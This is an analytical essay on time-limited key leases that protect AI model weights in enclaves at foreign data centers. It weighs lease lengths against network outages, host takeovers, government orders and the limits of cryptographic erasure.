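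Filters can have exceptions, however. Iran reportedly let selected users reach approved sites. A Gulf government that shut down public access but wanted its AI data centers to keep working could similarly exempt the home key service. If it did not, the lease would lapse. The owner would want this if the government were trying to take over the model, but it would also penalize a government that had merely forgotten the exemption.

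The pattern of missed renewals can help the owner find the cause. If every enclave stops renewing at once, the fault is probably on the owner's side. If every enclave in one country stops, the owner can check public measurements such as Cloudflare's to see whether the whole country is offline. If one data center stops while the networks around it are working, someone should call the site. These checks can't rule out a takeover during a real outage, because a host could wait for one and blame the missed renewals on it.

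### Amazon's expired leases

The October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, shows what can happen when a service that renews leases fails. AWS keeps a lease on each physical server that runs customers' virtual machines, and a management system has to check each server every few minutes to maintain the lease. Like key renewals, these checks depend on a central service, although the leases have nothing to do with encryption.

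AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how these checks stopped in its Northern Virginia region. The management system depends on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. Two copies of the program that updates DynamoDB's address records were running at once. One was delayed and wrote an old set of records over a newer one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, programs trying to connect to DynamoDB could no longer find it.

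Leases slowly began to expire. Engineers restored the records at 2:25 a.m., after two hours and 37 minutes, and the management system started to renew leases across the region. The region had so many servers that renewals timed out before the system could finish them. The system put the failed attempts back in the queue, which made the queue longer and caused more timeouts, a situation AWS calls "congestive collapse".

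The engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the management system, which cleared the queue. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m. Restoring the leases took three hours and three minutes, longer than the database outage. AWS's virtual machine service did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m. because of subsequent delays in setting up network connections for new virtual machines.

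Virtual machines that were already running kept working throughout, because an expired lease only stopped AWS from placing new machines on the server or changing the state of existing ones. An enclave would stop serving its model when its key lease lapsed, so a similar failure in a key service would do much more damage if leases lasted a few hours.

The outage at Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse service, was closer to what would happen to an enclave. Some of its servers' credentials expired without being renewed. Redshift's software tried to replace those servers, but AWS couldn't launch new ones, so the affected databases were stuck. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, almost 26 hours after DynamoDB recovered. If the leases on thousands of enclaves lapsed and the enclaves wiped themselves, they would also need new key releases and restarts, all at once, from a service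 that had just recovered.

A system that returns wrong data can do more harm than one that doesn't respond. During the outage, AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned. The site could bypass its account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid data instead, so the site locked out legitimate users. In the renewal exchange, a corrupted list of leases could make the home service send every enclave a signed order to stop and wipe. The enclaves would carry out the order within minutes, however long their leases were.

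After the outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity one of its load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, can remove when health checks fail. A key service could likewise limit how many stop orders it signs per hour without a second person's approval. If that person is slow to respond, the service can still let the leases end on their normal dates by not extending them.

A mistake with the signing key would be just as serious. In May 2026, the registry for Germany's .de addresses replaced its keys and began publishing invalid signatures. Systems that check these signatures rejected every .de address, and repeated lookups increased the load, according to Ohlsen. If a key service made this mistake, the enclaves would discard its lease extensions and keep retrying until their leases lapsed. The owner should therefore test a new signing key on a few enclaves before using it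 for the rest.

### Lease lengths these outages would have required

To survive an outage, a lease has to cover both the outage and the time since the last renewal. Assuming renewals every ten minutes, the table adds 15 minutes to the outage for that time and the wait until the next retry, then rounds up to the next hour.

| Event | Duration | Was the connection lost? | Shortest lease that would have survived |
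|---|---|---|---|
| Red Sea cuts, February 2024 | Six months to repair | Not for any country, but at least one route with a single supplier disappeared | 1 hour with several suppliers |
| Red Sea cuts, September 2025 | Five months to repair three of four cables | No, but connections were slower | 1 hour |
| Karib Cable in Saint Lucia, June 2026 | 20 hours | Yes, for this provider | 21 hours |
| Afghanistan shutdown, September 2025 | 47 hours | Yes | 48 hours |
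| Republic of Congo shutdown, March 2026 | 60 hours | Almost completely | 61 hours |
| Republic of Congo cable fault, January 2026 | 63 hours | No, but traffic fell by up to 82 percent | Several hours if some renewals got through, otherwise 64 hours |
| Uganda shutdown, January 2026 | 101 hours | Almost completely | 102 hours |
| Iran shutdown, February to May 2026 | 88 days | Almost completely, with exceptions for approved users | Just over 88 days, or 1 hour with an exemption |
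| Amazon outage, October 2025 | 5 hours 40 minutes until all leases were restored | The central service was unreachable, then overloaded | 6 hours |
| Strikes on Amazon's UAE data centers, March 2026 | Still disrupted in September | The buildings were damaged | None |

A 24-hour lease would have outlasted the Red Sea cuts, the failure in Saint Lucia and a key service outage like Amazon's. A three-day lease would also have covered the shutdowns in Afghanistan and the Republic of Congo. A lease would have had to last almost three months to cover Iran's shutdown, which would also let a thief use the model for that long.

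### Backup routes and key services

The simplest protection against a cable cut is a second route, but two cables may run through the same danger zone. Ponraj notes in *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down* that cables that look geographically separate may still share physical infrastructure. EIG was damaged in both Red Sea incidents and was one of the cables under the fishing boat in October 2026. FALCON was also among the cables damaged in 2025, and the tankers operated near it too. A data center in Abu Dhabi that bought capacity on both would have gained little protection from the second cable. It would do better to combine a cable from Fujairah with a land route through Saudi Arabia, supplied by different companies.

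A satellite link avoids the seabed and needs to carry only renewals, so it can be far smaller than the data center's main connection. But Starlink went down worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025 because of a fault in its software, and traffic in Yemen and Sudan fell by about half, according to Cloudflare. An enclave that relied only on Starlink would have kept running through the outage if it had a three-hour lease.

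The host also controls the roof where the satellite dish stands and the wire from the dish to the server, so it can unplug a satellite link as easily as a cable. Backup routes therefore reduce accidental lapses, but a hostile host can still cut the enclave off and cause the lease to lapse.

The home key service needs backups too. Cloud companies offer "availability zones", separate data centers in the same region that are meant to take over if another fails. The strikes in the UAE hit two zones at the same time, and Christian says standard recovery plans failed as a result. The DynamoDB fault in October 2025 affected a whole region without damaging any building. An owner should therefore run key services in several regions, preferably with different cloud providers. During the DynamoDB fault, customers who had copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies.

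However, those copies fell behind the Northern Virginia originals, which would be dangerous for a key service. If the owner ended a lease in one region and the order didn't reach the copy in another, the enclave could get an extension from that copy. To limit this, each copy could stop granting extensions if it has not received an up-to-date list of ended leases for an hour. The enclave could then get extensions for at most an hour after the owner's decision, but if the regions lost contact for longer than that, the copies would stop renewing leases for everyone.

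Each extra copy also gives thieves another place to break in, so the copies should hold only the key that signs extensions, as in the split service.

Backups can also have hidden dependencies on the system they are supposed to replace. Redshift customers in every AWS region lost one way of logging in for about an hour and a half because a defect made the software call a service in Northern Virginia. An owner can look for such dependencies by switching off the main key service and seeing whether the others keep working. The enclave's approved image should also contain the IP addresses of several key services, so the enclave can still reach one if DNS fails.

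Random renewal times keep the load even on ordinary days, but they do little after a long outage, when every enclave is already overdue. With 10,000 enclaves retrying about every two minutes, a recovering service would get

$$\frac{10{,}000}{120\ \text{s}} \approx 83\ \text{requests per second}$$

while a service that handles 20 renewals at a time can complete only about 17 per second. If it accepted every request, evidence would pile up until the 60-second challenges expired. The service would then discard reports that the enclaves had already produced, and they would have to start again, as Amazon's servers did.

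The service can avoid this by limiting how many challenges it sends. Each challenge commits it to checking a set of reports, so if it sends about 17 challenges a second and ignores the other requests, it can finish every renewal it starts. It should serve the leases closest to expiry first, because an enclave with two minutes left may have to wipe its model if it waits behind one with an hour left.

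## Choosing the lease length

A longer lease lets an honest data center keep running through a longer outage, but it gives a thief more time to use the model. The best length depends on how often outages and takeovers happen, how much harm an hour of each does, and how soon the owner would notice a takeover.

### Exposure and downtime

Suppose a lease lasts $L$ and the enclave renews it every $r$. If the enclave loses contact with the home key service, its lease has between $L - r$ and $L$ left. With a 24-hour lease renewed every ten minutes, that is at least 23 hours and 50 minutes. A host that seizes the building and cuts the connection therefore gets an exposure window of at most $L$, even if nobody at home notices.

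A careful host would leave the connection alone. The service would then keep extending the lease until the owner noticed the takeover and decided to act, which takes a time $D$. The host can drop the stop order and use up the rest of the lease, so the exposure window is at most

$$D + L$$

Since renewals don't show who controls the building, $D$ could be days or weeks. If $D$ is five days, shortening the lease from 45 days to one day cuts the window from 50 days to six. Shortening it to one hour only cuts the window to five days and an hour. The owner would then gain more by noticing sooner, perhaps by posting its own staff at the site. If it noticed within a day, a one-day lease would give a window of at most two days.

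A stop order can end access before the lease expires if the host relays it. In *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses enclaves to protect add-on components for a model, a revocation signed by the owner takes effect as soon as the enclave receives it. *Revocation-Ready CP-ABE Key Management for Blockchain-Based IoT Data Sharing* (2026) relies on fixed periods instead. A revoked user loses access once the current period ends and the owner has re-encrypted the keys for the next one. The paper calls this a "tunable bound on exposure" and warns that it can't replace immediate revocation everywhere.

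The cost of a short lease is downtime. An outage that ends before the lease does costs nothing. A longer one stops the model for the rest of the outage, plus the time $T$ that the enclave needs to get a new key release and reload the weights. If $f_i$ is the expected number of outages of length $d_i$ over some period, the expected downtime is

$$\sum_{d_i > L} f_i\,(d_i - L + T)$$

This formula ignores the renewal interval, which adds at most ten minutes per outage.

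### A worked example

The outages in this example are invented. Over ten years, a data center loses contact with the key service 28 times: 20 times for 30 minutes, five times for six hours, twice for three days and once for 20 days. Reloading takes an hour. If the host keeps the connection up after a takeover, the owner needs five days to notice.

| Lease length | Lapses in ten years | Downtime in ten years | Exposure if the host cuts the connection | Exposure if the host keeps it |
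|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 654 hours | Up to 1 hour | Up to 5 days and 1 hour |
| 1 day | 3 | 555 hours | Up to 1 day | Up to 6 days |
| 7 days | 1 | 313 hours | Up to 7 days | Up to 12 days |
| 45 days | 0 | None | Up to 45 days | Up to 50 days |

With the one-hour lease, each six-hour outage causes six hours of downtime: five after the lease lapses and one to reload. The two three-day outages cause 72 hours each, and the 20-day outage causes 480. The model is still available 99.25 percent of the time. But an operator that had promised its customers 99.9 percent could have only 88 hours of downtime in ten years, and of these four leases only the 45-day one would stay within that limit.

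Longer leases bring diminishing returns. Extending the lease from one hour to one day saves 99 hours of downtime and adds 23 hours of exposure per takeover. Extending it from seven days to 45 saves 313 hours of downtime but adds 38 days of exposure per takeover.

Each extra hour of lease saves an hour of downtime in every outage that outlasts the lease, and adds an hour of exposure to every takeover. Leaving reload time aside, a longer lease is worthwhile as long as

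$$\frac{\text{number of outages longer than } L}{\text{number of takeovers}} > \frac{\text{harm from an hour of exposure}}{\text{harm from an hour of downtime}}$$

Suppose takeovers happen once a century, or 0.1 times per decade. Three of the outages last longer than six hours, so for leases between six hours and three days the left side is $3/0.1 = 30$. Only one outage lasts longer than three days, so for longer leases the left side falls to 10. An owner who considers an hour of exposure 20 times as harmful as an hour of downtime should therefore choose a lease of three days, plus a few minutes for the renewal interval. An owner who considers it 1,000 times as harmful should choose the shortest lease that leaves time to retry a failed renewal.

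The rule treats every hour of exposure as equally harmful. This is roughly right for a thief who only asks the model questions, but a physical attack on the chips does no harm until it succeeds. If such an attack took three days and the owner needed five days to notice the takeover, the attack would succeed under any lease length. If the owner noticed within an hour, a one-day lease would stop the attack, but a seven-day lease wouldn't.

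The table also overstates the loss from some lapses. When a country loses its whole connection to the outside world, a data center there can serve only local users anyway. Suppose the 20-day outage is a cut of this kind and 70 percent of the site's requests normally come from abroad. With the seven-day lease, the operator would lose only as much business in the 313 hours of downtime as it normally gets in 94 hours. If the key service itself fails, the operator loses the foreign business too, because those customers could otherwise still reach the model.

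The remaining users may suffer more, however. A hospital that can't reach any foreign service during the cut has no substitute when the local model stops.

### When a war brings both

In the example so far, outages and takeovers are unrelated, but a war can cause both. Fighting that cuts the cables may also bring soldiers into the data center, and a government under attack has more reason to take control of models on its territory.

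Suppose the 20-day outage comes from a war, and the war brings a one in five chance of a takeover. The expected number of takeovers in ten years rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The owner also gains less from a longer lease, because in one out of five of these outages the longer lease would keep the model running for whoever had seized it. The owner would want the model to continue in an average of 0.8 long outages over the ten years.

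For leases between six hours and three days, the left side of the rule is now

$$\frac{2 + 0.8}{0.3} \approx 9.3$$

instead of 30. For leases between one and six hours it is 26. The owner who considers exposure 20 times as harmful as downtime should now choose six hours instead of three days.

The exact answer depends on invented numbers, but the general result should hold wherever war is the most likely cause of both long outages and takeovers. The longest outages are then the most likely to accompany a takeover, so the owner shouldn't choose a lease long enough to cover them. A second data center in the same country wouldn't help much, since a war could cut off both and their leases would lapse together.

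### How other systems chose their expiry times

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton worked out how long a lease should be. Their server's lease lets a workstation reuse its copy of a file without checking for changes. Before anyone can change the file, the server must get approval from every leaseholder or, if one doesn't answer, wait for that lease to end. A model owner who can't reach an enclave must also wait for its lease to end.

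The workstation can use the lease for slightly less time than the server grants:

$$t_c = \max(0,\; t_s - (m_{prop} + 2m_{proc}) - \varepsilon)$$

Here $t_s$ is the term the server grants, $m_{prop}$ the time a message spends on the network, $m_{proc}$ the time a computer takes to send or receive it, and $\varepsilon$ an allowance for clock error. With $N$ workstations that each read the file $R$ times a second and write to it $W$ times a second, and $S$ workstations sharing it, the server handles

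$$\frac{2NR}{1 + Rt_c} + NSW$$

messages a second. The first part counts requests to extend leases and the replies. It shrinks as the lease gets longer, because each extension then covers more reads. The second part counts requests for approval to change a file. A lease reduces the load only if $\alpha = 2R/(SW)$ is greater than 1 and the usable term is longer than $1/(R(\alpha - 1))$. A lease that expires before the workstation can use it is worse than none, since it delays writes without helping reads.

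In a recording of one workstation recompiling a program, $R$ was 0.864. Ten-second leases cut the checking traffic to about a tenth of its level without leases, and left the server's total traffic only 4.5 percent higher than with endless leases. On a slower network with a 100-millisecond round trip, responses were 10.1 percent slower with ten-second leases than with endless ones, and 3.6 percent slower with 30-second leases. Gray and Cheriton concluded that leases of 10 to 30 seconds were long enough.

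Their finding for very short terms doesn't apply to key leases, because a workstation whose lease has ended requests another and continues, while an enclave has to reload up to a terabyte of weights. They also assumed that failures were too rare to affect average response times, but outages are the main reason to lengthen a key lease. Their reason for longer terms was server load, which hardly matters here because renewals are small and infrequent. If load did become a problem, leases could cover groups. Yin, Alvisi and colleagues found in *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems* that leases on whole volumes of files could cut server messages by 40 percent in a simulation of web traffic.

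A closer precedent is *Keypad* (Geambasu, John and colleagues, 2011), a file system for laptops and USB sticks designed to limit the damage from theft. Keypad encrypts each file with its own key and keeps the keys on a remote server. When a program opens a file, the laptop downloads the key, and the server records the request. After a set time, the laptop erases the key, or requests it again if the file is still in use. After a theft, the owner tells the server to refuse further requests.

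Geambasu and colleagues tested key expiry times in Keypad by compiling the Apache web server, a task with 75,744 reads and writes. Over a simulated 3G phone connection, compiling took 79.4 minutes when keys expired after one second and 9.2 minutes when they expired after 100 seconds. With the 100-second expiry, only 486 reads and writes required contacting the key server, and longer expiry times brought little further benefit. One of the designers used Keypad on a laptop for 12 days. With a 100-second expiry and some keys fetched in advance, the laptop held an average of 38 keys at a time.

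Under Keypad, the owner must treat a file as compromised if the laptop fetched its key in the 100 seconds before the theft, because a thief who takes a running laptop may be able to copy the keys in its memory. Most files are still safe. An AI enclave has the whole model in memory at all times, so a shorter lease limits how long a thief can use the model but doesn't reduce how much of it is in memory.

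Keypad deals with lost connections by letting the owner's phone hold recent keys and pass them to the laptop over Bluetooth. This works if the thief takes only the laptop. Similarly, a second signing service inside the host country, perhaps at the owner's local office, could keep renewing a data center's leases when the cables failed, but a government that seized the data center could seize that office too.

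Leases on attestation results can be much shorter. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents that call tools on remote servers, where each protected call needs a lease based on a recent attestation of the server. In the simulated attacks, the server's state changed between the attestation and the call. Limiting the attestation's age to 50 milliseconds blocked every attack, while a limit of 500 milliseconds blocked 60 percent and a limit of five seconds blocked none. A time limit stops only attacks that take longer than the limit, so a seven-day lease can't stop a three-day attack on the chips.

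C8s, a design for running groups of protected machines, uses expiring certificates for much the same purpose as a key lease. According to *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a machine must pass attestation again to replace its certificate, and this requirement is the only way to revoke access. If the certificate service fails, running machines continue until their certificates expire, but new ones can't join. Certificates for public websites last far longer. Under rules from the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body, their maximum life fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029. The nonprofit Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days.

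| What expires | Lifetime | What a lapse costs |
|---|---|---|
| Right to reuse a file in *Leases* | 10 to 30 seconds | One more request to the server |
| File key in Keypad | 100 seconds | One more request to the server |
| Attestation result in the tests by Ding and colleagues | 50 milliseconds to 5 seconds | A new attestation |
| Video license in Axinom's samples | 200 seconds | The film stops |
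| AI chip license in Petrie's example | 5.8 days | The chip halts until it gets a new license |
| Website certificate | About 6 to 200 days | Browsers warn visitors away |
| Key lease for a large model | Hours to days | The model stops, and the enclave must reload it |

Designers choose leases of seconds when renewal is quick and a lapse only requires one more request. They allow days when a lapse takes a service down and somebody may have to repair it, as is the case with key leases.

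### Grace periods and reduced service

If the model works normally during a grace period, a seven-day lease with two days' grace is effectively a nine-day lease, and a host that blocks renewals can use the model for all nine days. A grace period therefore has to restrict what the enclave can do.

The enclave could stop answering but keep the weights in memory, so it could resume as soon as the connection returned. This would save only the time to reload, which in the worked example is eight hours in ten years with a one-hour lease, and less with longer ones. But it would also give a host that wanted to extract the weights more time with a running chip.

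Cutting the number of requests helps honest users more, but it does little to stop a thief. A tenth of the daily capacity in the earlier token-budget example is 86 million tokens, enough for over 100,000 pages of text. That limit would barely affect someone who wants answers to a few hard questions about weapons or computer break-ins.

The enclave could instead serve only customers on a list, such as hospitals, which would each sign requests with their own key. The host couldn't forge those signatures. But a host government could order a hospital to hand over its key or submit questions on the government's behalf, so the list protects better against a rogue data center company than against a state.

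An enclave in its grace period could also wipe the model after an idle hour, to guard against a host that wants the weights and has little interest in the model's answers. CleanOS, a mobile operating system that Columbia University researchers presented in 2012, similarly encrypts sensitive data in memory that hasn't been used for a while. A host could prevent the wipe by sending a trivial request every few minutes, unless the enclave counted only requests from listed customers.

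The most promising form of reduced service is a weaker model. The owner could grant a one-day lease for its newest model and a 45-day lease for an older one. When the first lease lapses, the enclave wipes the newest model and loads the older one from the local disk, using a key it already holds. This works without a connection, so local users keep a useful service through almost any outage. A hostile host also gets the older model for 45 days, so the owner should choose one whose misuse it could tolerate. A model whose weights are already public would need no lease.

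The owner should probably allow no grace period for the newest model. Geambasu and colleagues argue that people with highly sensitive files would rather lose access temporarily than risk someone reading them without a record. A model owner can make this choice in advance, and the operator can plan for it.

### Lease lengths that follow the threat level

A model owner could vary the lease length, granting seven days in calm times and one day when a war or coup seems likely. Similarly, Gray and Cheriton's server could choose a different term for each file and workstation, and Ding and colleagues require fresher attestations for riskier tool calls.

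If the site cooperates, a switch to shorter leases would take effect at the next renewal, within about ten minutes. But the host may know about a coup before the owner does, and could block renewals while every enclave still had almost seven days left on its lease. An owner who uses long leases in calm times therefore has to accept seven days of exposure if the host can act without warning. The missed renewals would alert the owner, but it could no longer shorten those leases.

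An outsider could exploit shorter leases too. For example, an enemy of the host country could stop the country's AI services by staging a threat that made the owner switch to one-day leases, then cutting the cables for two days. With seven-day leases, the models would have kept running. Even without such a trick, a crisis tends to make outages more likely just when the owner shortens the leases. Under the earlier rule, shortening them is worthwhile only if the crisis increases the risk of a takeover by a larger factor than it increases the risk of a long outage.

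A host might also invent a reason to ask for a longer lease, such as two weeks of cable repairs. The owner can check the claim with the cable company and, if it is true, grant an extension that ends on the announced completion date.

Ding and colleagues let uncertainty raise a call's risk level but never lower it automatically. This works because a mistaken refusal blocks only one call. If an owner applied the same rule to leases, every rumor of unrest would shorten all the leases in a country, and the host government might take each change as a public accusation. A fixed lease of one to three days would avoid most of these problems. The owner could use a shorter lease only after events that both sides had listed in advance, such as the evacuation of the owner's embassy.

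### Who may refuse a renewal

The parties disagree about lease length partly because they face different risks. The owner suffers most from a stolen or misused model, so it wants short leases. The operator has to compensate customers for downtime, so it wants leases that outlast any outage it can foresee. These two can bargain over the number of days, but a host government may object to the arrangement itself, because it lets a foreign company shut down a model that the country's ministries and hospitals use.

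In June 2026, an IBM roundtable in Saudi Arabia discussed this kind of dependence. The main question was who controls the infrastructure, models and keys "when conditions change", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IBM: Saudi AI Sovereignty No Longer Just About Data Location* (2026). It was a company event, so it doesn't establish the Saudi government's position. Two days after the article appeared, the US government provided a concrete example of what such worries are about.

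At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the example it had seen was minor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

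The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures. The order did not involve key leases. But if a company had received the same order and stopped renewing leases abroad on the evening of June 12, a one-day lease would have lapsed on June 13 and a seven-day lease on June 19, while a 45-day lease would have outlasted the order.

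However, a long lease might not have satisfied the law. The order required the owner to suspend access at once, so the owner would presumably have had to send stop orders as well. A host government that wanted to keep the model could have blocked them, leaving the owner unable to comply.

Host governments would also have had trouble predicting the order from published rules. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for advanced models and disclaiming any licensing requirement, as the think tank Al Habtoor Research Centre points out. A Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether export law covered the June 12 order. In May 2025, the administration had rescinded the rule that was to create an export category for model weights. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August without publishing it, and the Center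 for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto...*, an October 2026 analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner notes that it is unclear which models the administration's unpublished licensing framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other foreign governments. A government deciding whether to rely on leased weights would need to know both.

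The June order is strong evidence that a home government can make a company withdraw a model within hours. It is weaker evidence that the United States would do this to put pressure on a particular host, since the order also cut off American customers. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was also difficult to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. But a lease would make a narrower order easier, because the owner could stop renewals in one country without cutting off customers in others.

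One reply to the host government's objection is to share control over renewals. The enclave's approved image can contain several parties' public keys and a rule for how many must sign an extension. The choice of rule decides who has the last word:

| Signatures needed to extend the lease | Can the owner stop the model alone? | Can the host government keep it running alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's | Yes | No |
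| The owner's and the host government's | Yes | No |
| Either the owner's or the host government's | No | Yes |
| Any two from the owner, the host government and a third party | No | No |

If there are only two signers and both must sign, the host government gains only the ability to stop the model, which it could already do by cutting the power. If either signature is enough, the host can renew its own lease after a takeover. A useful compromise needs a third party that neither government controls, perhaps an institution in another country.

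The drawback for the owner would be slower decisions. If the third party took three days to agree that a takeover had happened, the exposure window would be three days longer. The host might also pressure the third party, and the home government might forbid the export of weights under a lease it couldn't end.

Parts of this arrangement already exist, but shared control over ending a model's lease is still only a proposal. OutLayer's *MPC Vaults* describes a service in which several key holders jointly release a master key to an enclave without any one of them assembling the whole key. The two signatures on a Weight Custody Manifest cover the release policy, not each renewal. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) suggests that two parties could separately approve each new version of a protected AI service, and leaves time-limited authorization to future work.

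A simpler option is for the owner to promise 30 days' notice before it stops renewing, except after a takeover or another event on an agreed list. The host would then have time to switch to another model, and the lease could stay at one day. However, the host would have to trust the owner's promise. If the owner guaranteed it by handing over 30 days of signed extensions, a thief could use them too, and the lease would in effect last 30 days.

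The parties could also agree on who decides whether an exception applies. In its statement, Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but asks that the process be transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A host government could ask for the same process before a lease lapses for political reasons, with a right to see the grounds and answer them. It could also ask that any refusal to renew exclude the older fallback model. The June order left Anthropic's other models available, so a site with a fallback would have kept some service.

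A contract between the owner and the host can't guarantee a notice period unless the home government has agreed to it. Anthropic disabled its models on the day the letter arrived, and promising a customer 30 days' notice wouldn't have given it the right to wait. The notice period would have to be part of an agreement between the two governments.

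## What a lapsed lease erases

The lease eventually runs out if the owner stops renewing it, whether by choice or on its government's orders. The enclave is then supposed to stop serving the model and wipe the data key and the readable weights. The host still has the encrypted files, every answer the model has given it, and any network traffic it has recorded.

### What goes and what stays

What a lapsed lease erases depends on whether code checks the lease only when the weights load, continuously, or at each read. The table assumes that this code works and that the host doesn't interfere.

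| Where keys or weights exist | Checked only at loading | Enforced continuously | Enforced at each read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home key service | Keeps its keys, refuses new releases | Keeps its keys, refuses renewals and new releases | Keeps its keys, refuses renewals and new releases |
| Data key in enclave memory | Stays if the program kept it after loading | Wiped | Wiped |
| Readable weights in CPU memory | Leftovers from loading stay | Wiped | Any small portion in use is wiped |
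| Readable weights in GPU memory | Stay, and the model keeps running | Wiped | The small portion in use is wiped |
| Encrypted files on the host's disks | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Backups of those files | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Answers already produced | Stay | Stay | Stay |

The home key service keeps the wrapping key so that, after an accidental outage, it can release the data key again and the enclave can reload the model from the local disk without downloading a terabyte. But anyone who steals the wrapping key from the home service years later could also open the files abroad. When the owner retires a model for good, it should destroy every copy of both keys, including its own backups.

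CPU memory can contain weights even though the GPU does most of the computation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how data reaches an H100 GPU in confidential mode. The confidential VM encrypts the data with a key it shares with the GPU and places the encrypted data in a buffer that the host can see. The GPU then copies it into protected memory and decrypts it. To send weights this way, the enclave first has to decrypt them with the data key, which can leave readable copies in CPU memory. Some serving programs also keep a spare copy there for quick reloading.

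The enclave may also have saved secrets to disk. Some processors can give an enclave a key derived from the chip and the software launched in the enclave. If the enclave encrypted the data key with this derived key and saved it, it could recover the data key after a restart without contacting the home service. The owner's approved image should therefore never save the data key, even encrypted.

As the Agentic AI Foundation article states it, the Weight Custody Manifest's wipe rule covers only the held key. Anyone who deploys the manifest for a large model should extend the rule to the readable weights.

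A lapsed lease cannot erase answers the model has already produced. The server in the token-budget example could produce 864 million tokens in a day, and a host could use them to train an imitation of the model. Because a lapse stops new answers, a shorter exposure window leaves the host with less training material.

### Erasing data by deleting its key

The encrypted files stay on the host's disks, but without the data key they are useless unless someone breaks the encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recognizes deleting the key as a way to erase data and calls it "cryptographic erase". Its current standard is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, SP 800-88 Revision 2), which replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025.

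A 256-bit key has about $10^{77}$ possible values, far too many for anyone to try, so someone who has only the encrypted file must find a weakness in the cipher or a copy of the key. Deleting the key, known as cryptographic erasure, takes a fraction of a second, however large the file is. Chandramouli and Hibbard's public draft of July 2025 says this may be the only practical option for cloud storage, where the customer can't reach the physical disks. An owner with encrypted weights on a foreign host's disks is in the same position.

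The draft also lists conditions, and a running enclave fails several of them.

- **The owner must have encrypted all the data before storing it.** The files on disk meet this condition. The weights in GPU memory don't, because the enclave has already decrypted them, so deleting the data key has no effect on them. According to a summary of the final edition by BitRaser, which sells erasure software, unencrypted data requires other methods, and the guidelines count working memory as storage.
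- **Every copy of the key must go.** The enclave has one copy and the owner can recover another. The draft warns that someone could use a backed-up key to recover the data later. In a key lease, this "someone" is supposed to be the owner, so a lapse locks the files without permanently erasing them.
- **The owner must know where the keys are.** This is harder than it sounds. AES-256, a standard cipher, expands its 32-byte key into 240 bytes of working keys, and the first 32 of those bytes are the original key. A wipe that clears only the variable called "key" would miss them.

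For this reason, the draft recommends a second erasure method for data encrypted in software, unless the organization is confident that it has protected the keys and destroyed every copy. NIST says the final edition adds guidance on wiping keys and clarifies when an organization may rely on keys managed outside the storage device, as they are in a home key service.

Researchers tried to make data disappear this way long before anyone applied the idea to model weights. In *The Ephemerizer* (2005), Radia Perlman of Sun Microsystems proposed a service that publishes public keys, each with an expiry date. A sender encrypts a message with a secret key, then encrypts that key with one of the service's public keys. The recipient needs the service's help to read the message. On the expiry date, the service destroys the matching private key, which makes every stored copy of the encrypted message unreadable,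 including backups the sender never knew about.

Perlman's design assumes that the recipient's computer doesn't keep the readable message or its key. A recipient who saves a copy of either before the deadline can read the message forever. An enclave that has loaded a model already holds a readable copy of the weights, so it can still read them after the lease lapses.

Vanish, which Roxana Geambasu and colleagues at the University of Washington presented in 2009, removed the central service. It split each message's key into pieces and scattered them across Vuze, a file-sharing network of about a million computers. Those computers normally deleted stored entries after about eight hours, and once enough pieces had disappeared, nobody could reconstruct the key.

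Scott Wolchok and colleagues broke Vanish within months. In *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (2010), they joined the network under many false identities and copied the entries they were given to store before those entries expired. They could recover the keys of more than 99 percent of Vanish messages, at about a hundredth of the cost Vanish's designers had predicted.

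Vanish relied on strangers' computers to forget, with no way to check what software they ran. Attestation gives the owner of a key lease that check. But every enclave that has loaded the model has a full copy of it, whereas a computer in Vanish had only a piece of a key. Suppose a hostile host controls 1,000 enclaves, each running its own copy of the model, and each wipe has a one in 10,000 chance of failing independently. The chance that at least one fails is

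$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

and one readable copy is all the host needs.

### How NVIDIA protects GPU memory

Cohere notes that CPU memory has a built-in form of cryptographic erasure, because its encryption keys disappear when the enclave shuts down. The GPU that Gu and colleagues examined has no equivalent for its memory.

On the H100, a firewall blocks outside access to a protected region that can cover about 90 percent of the GPU's memory. The GPU doesn't encrypt that region, because NVIDIA's threat model excludes the invasive physical attacks that a host state might attempt.

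NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes the weights as readable only inside protected CPU and GPU memory. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a marketing page, describes a voice AI product whose weights stay "encrypted throughout active inference", which can't be literally true at the moment the chip multiplies them.

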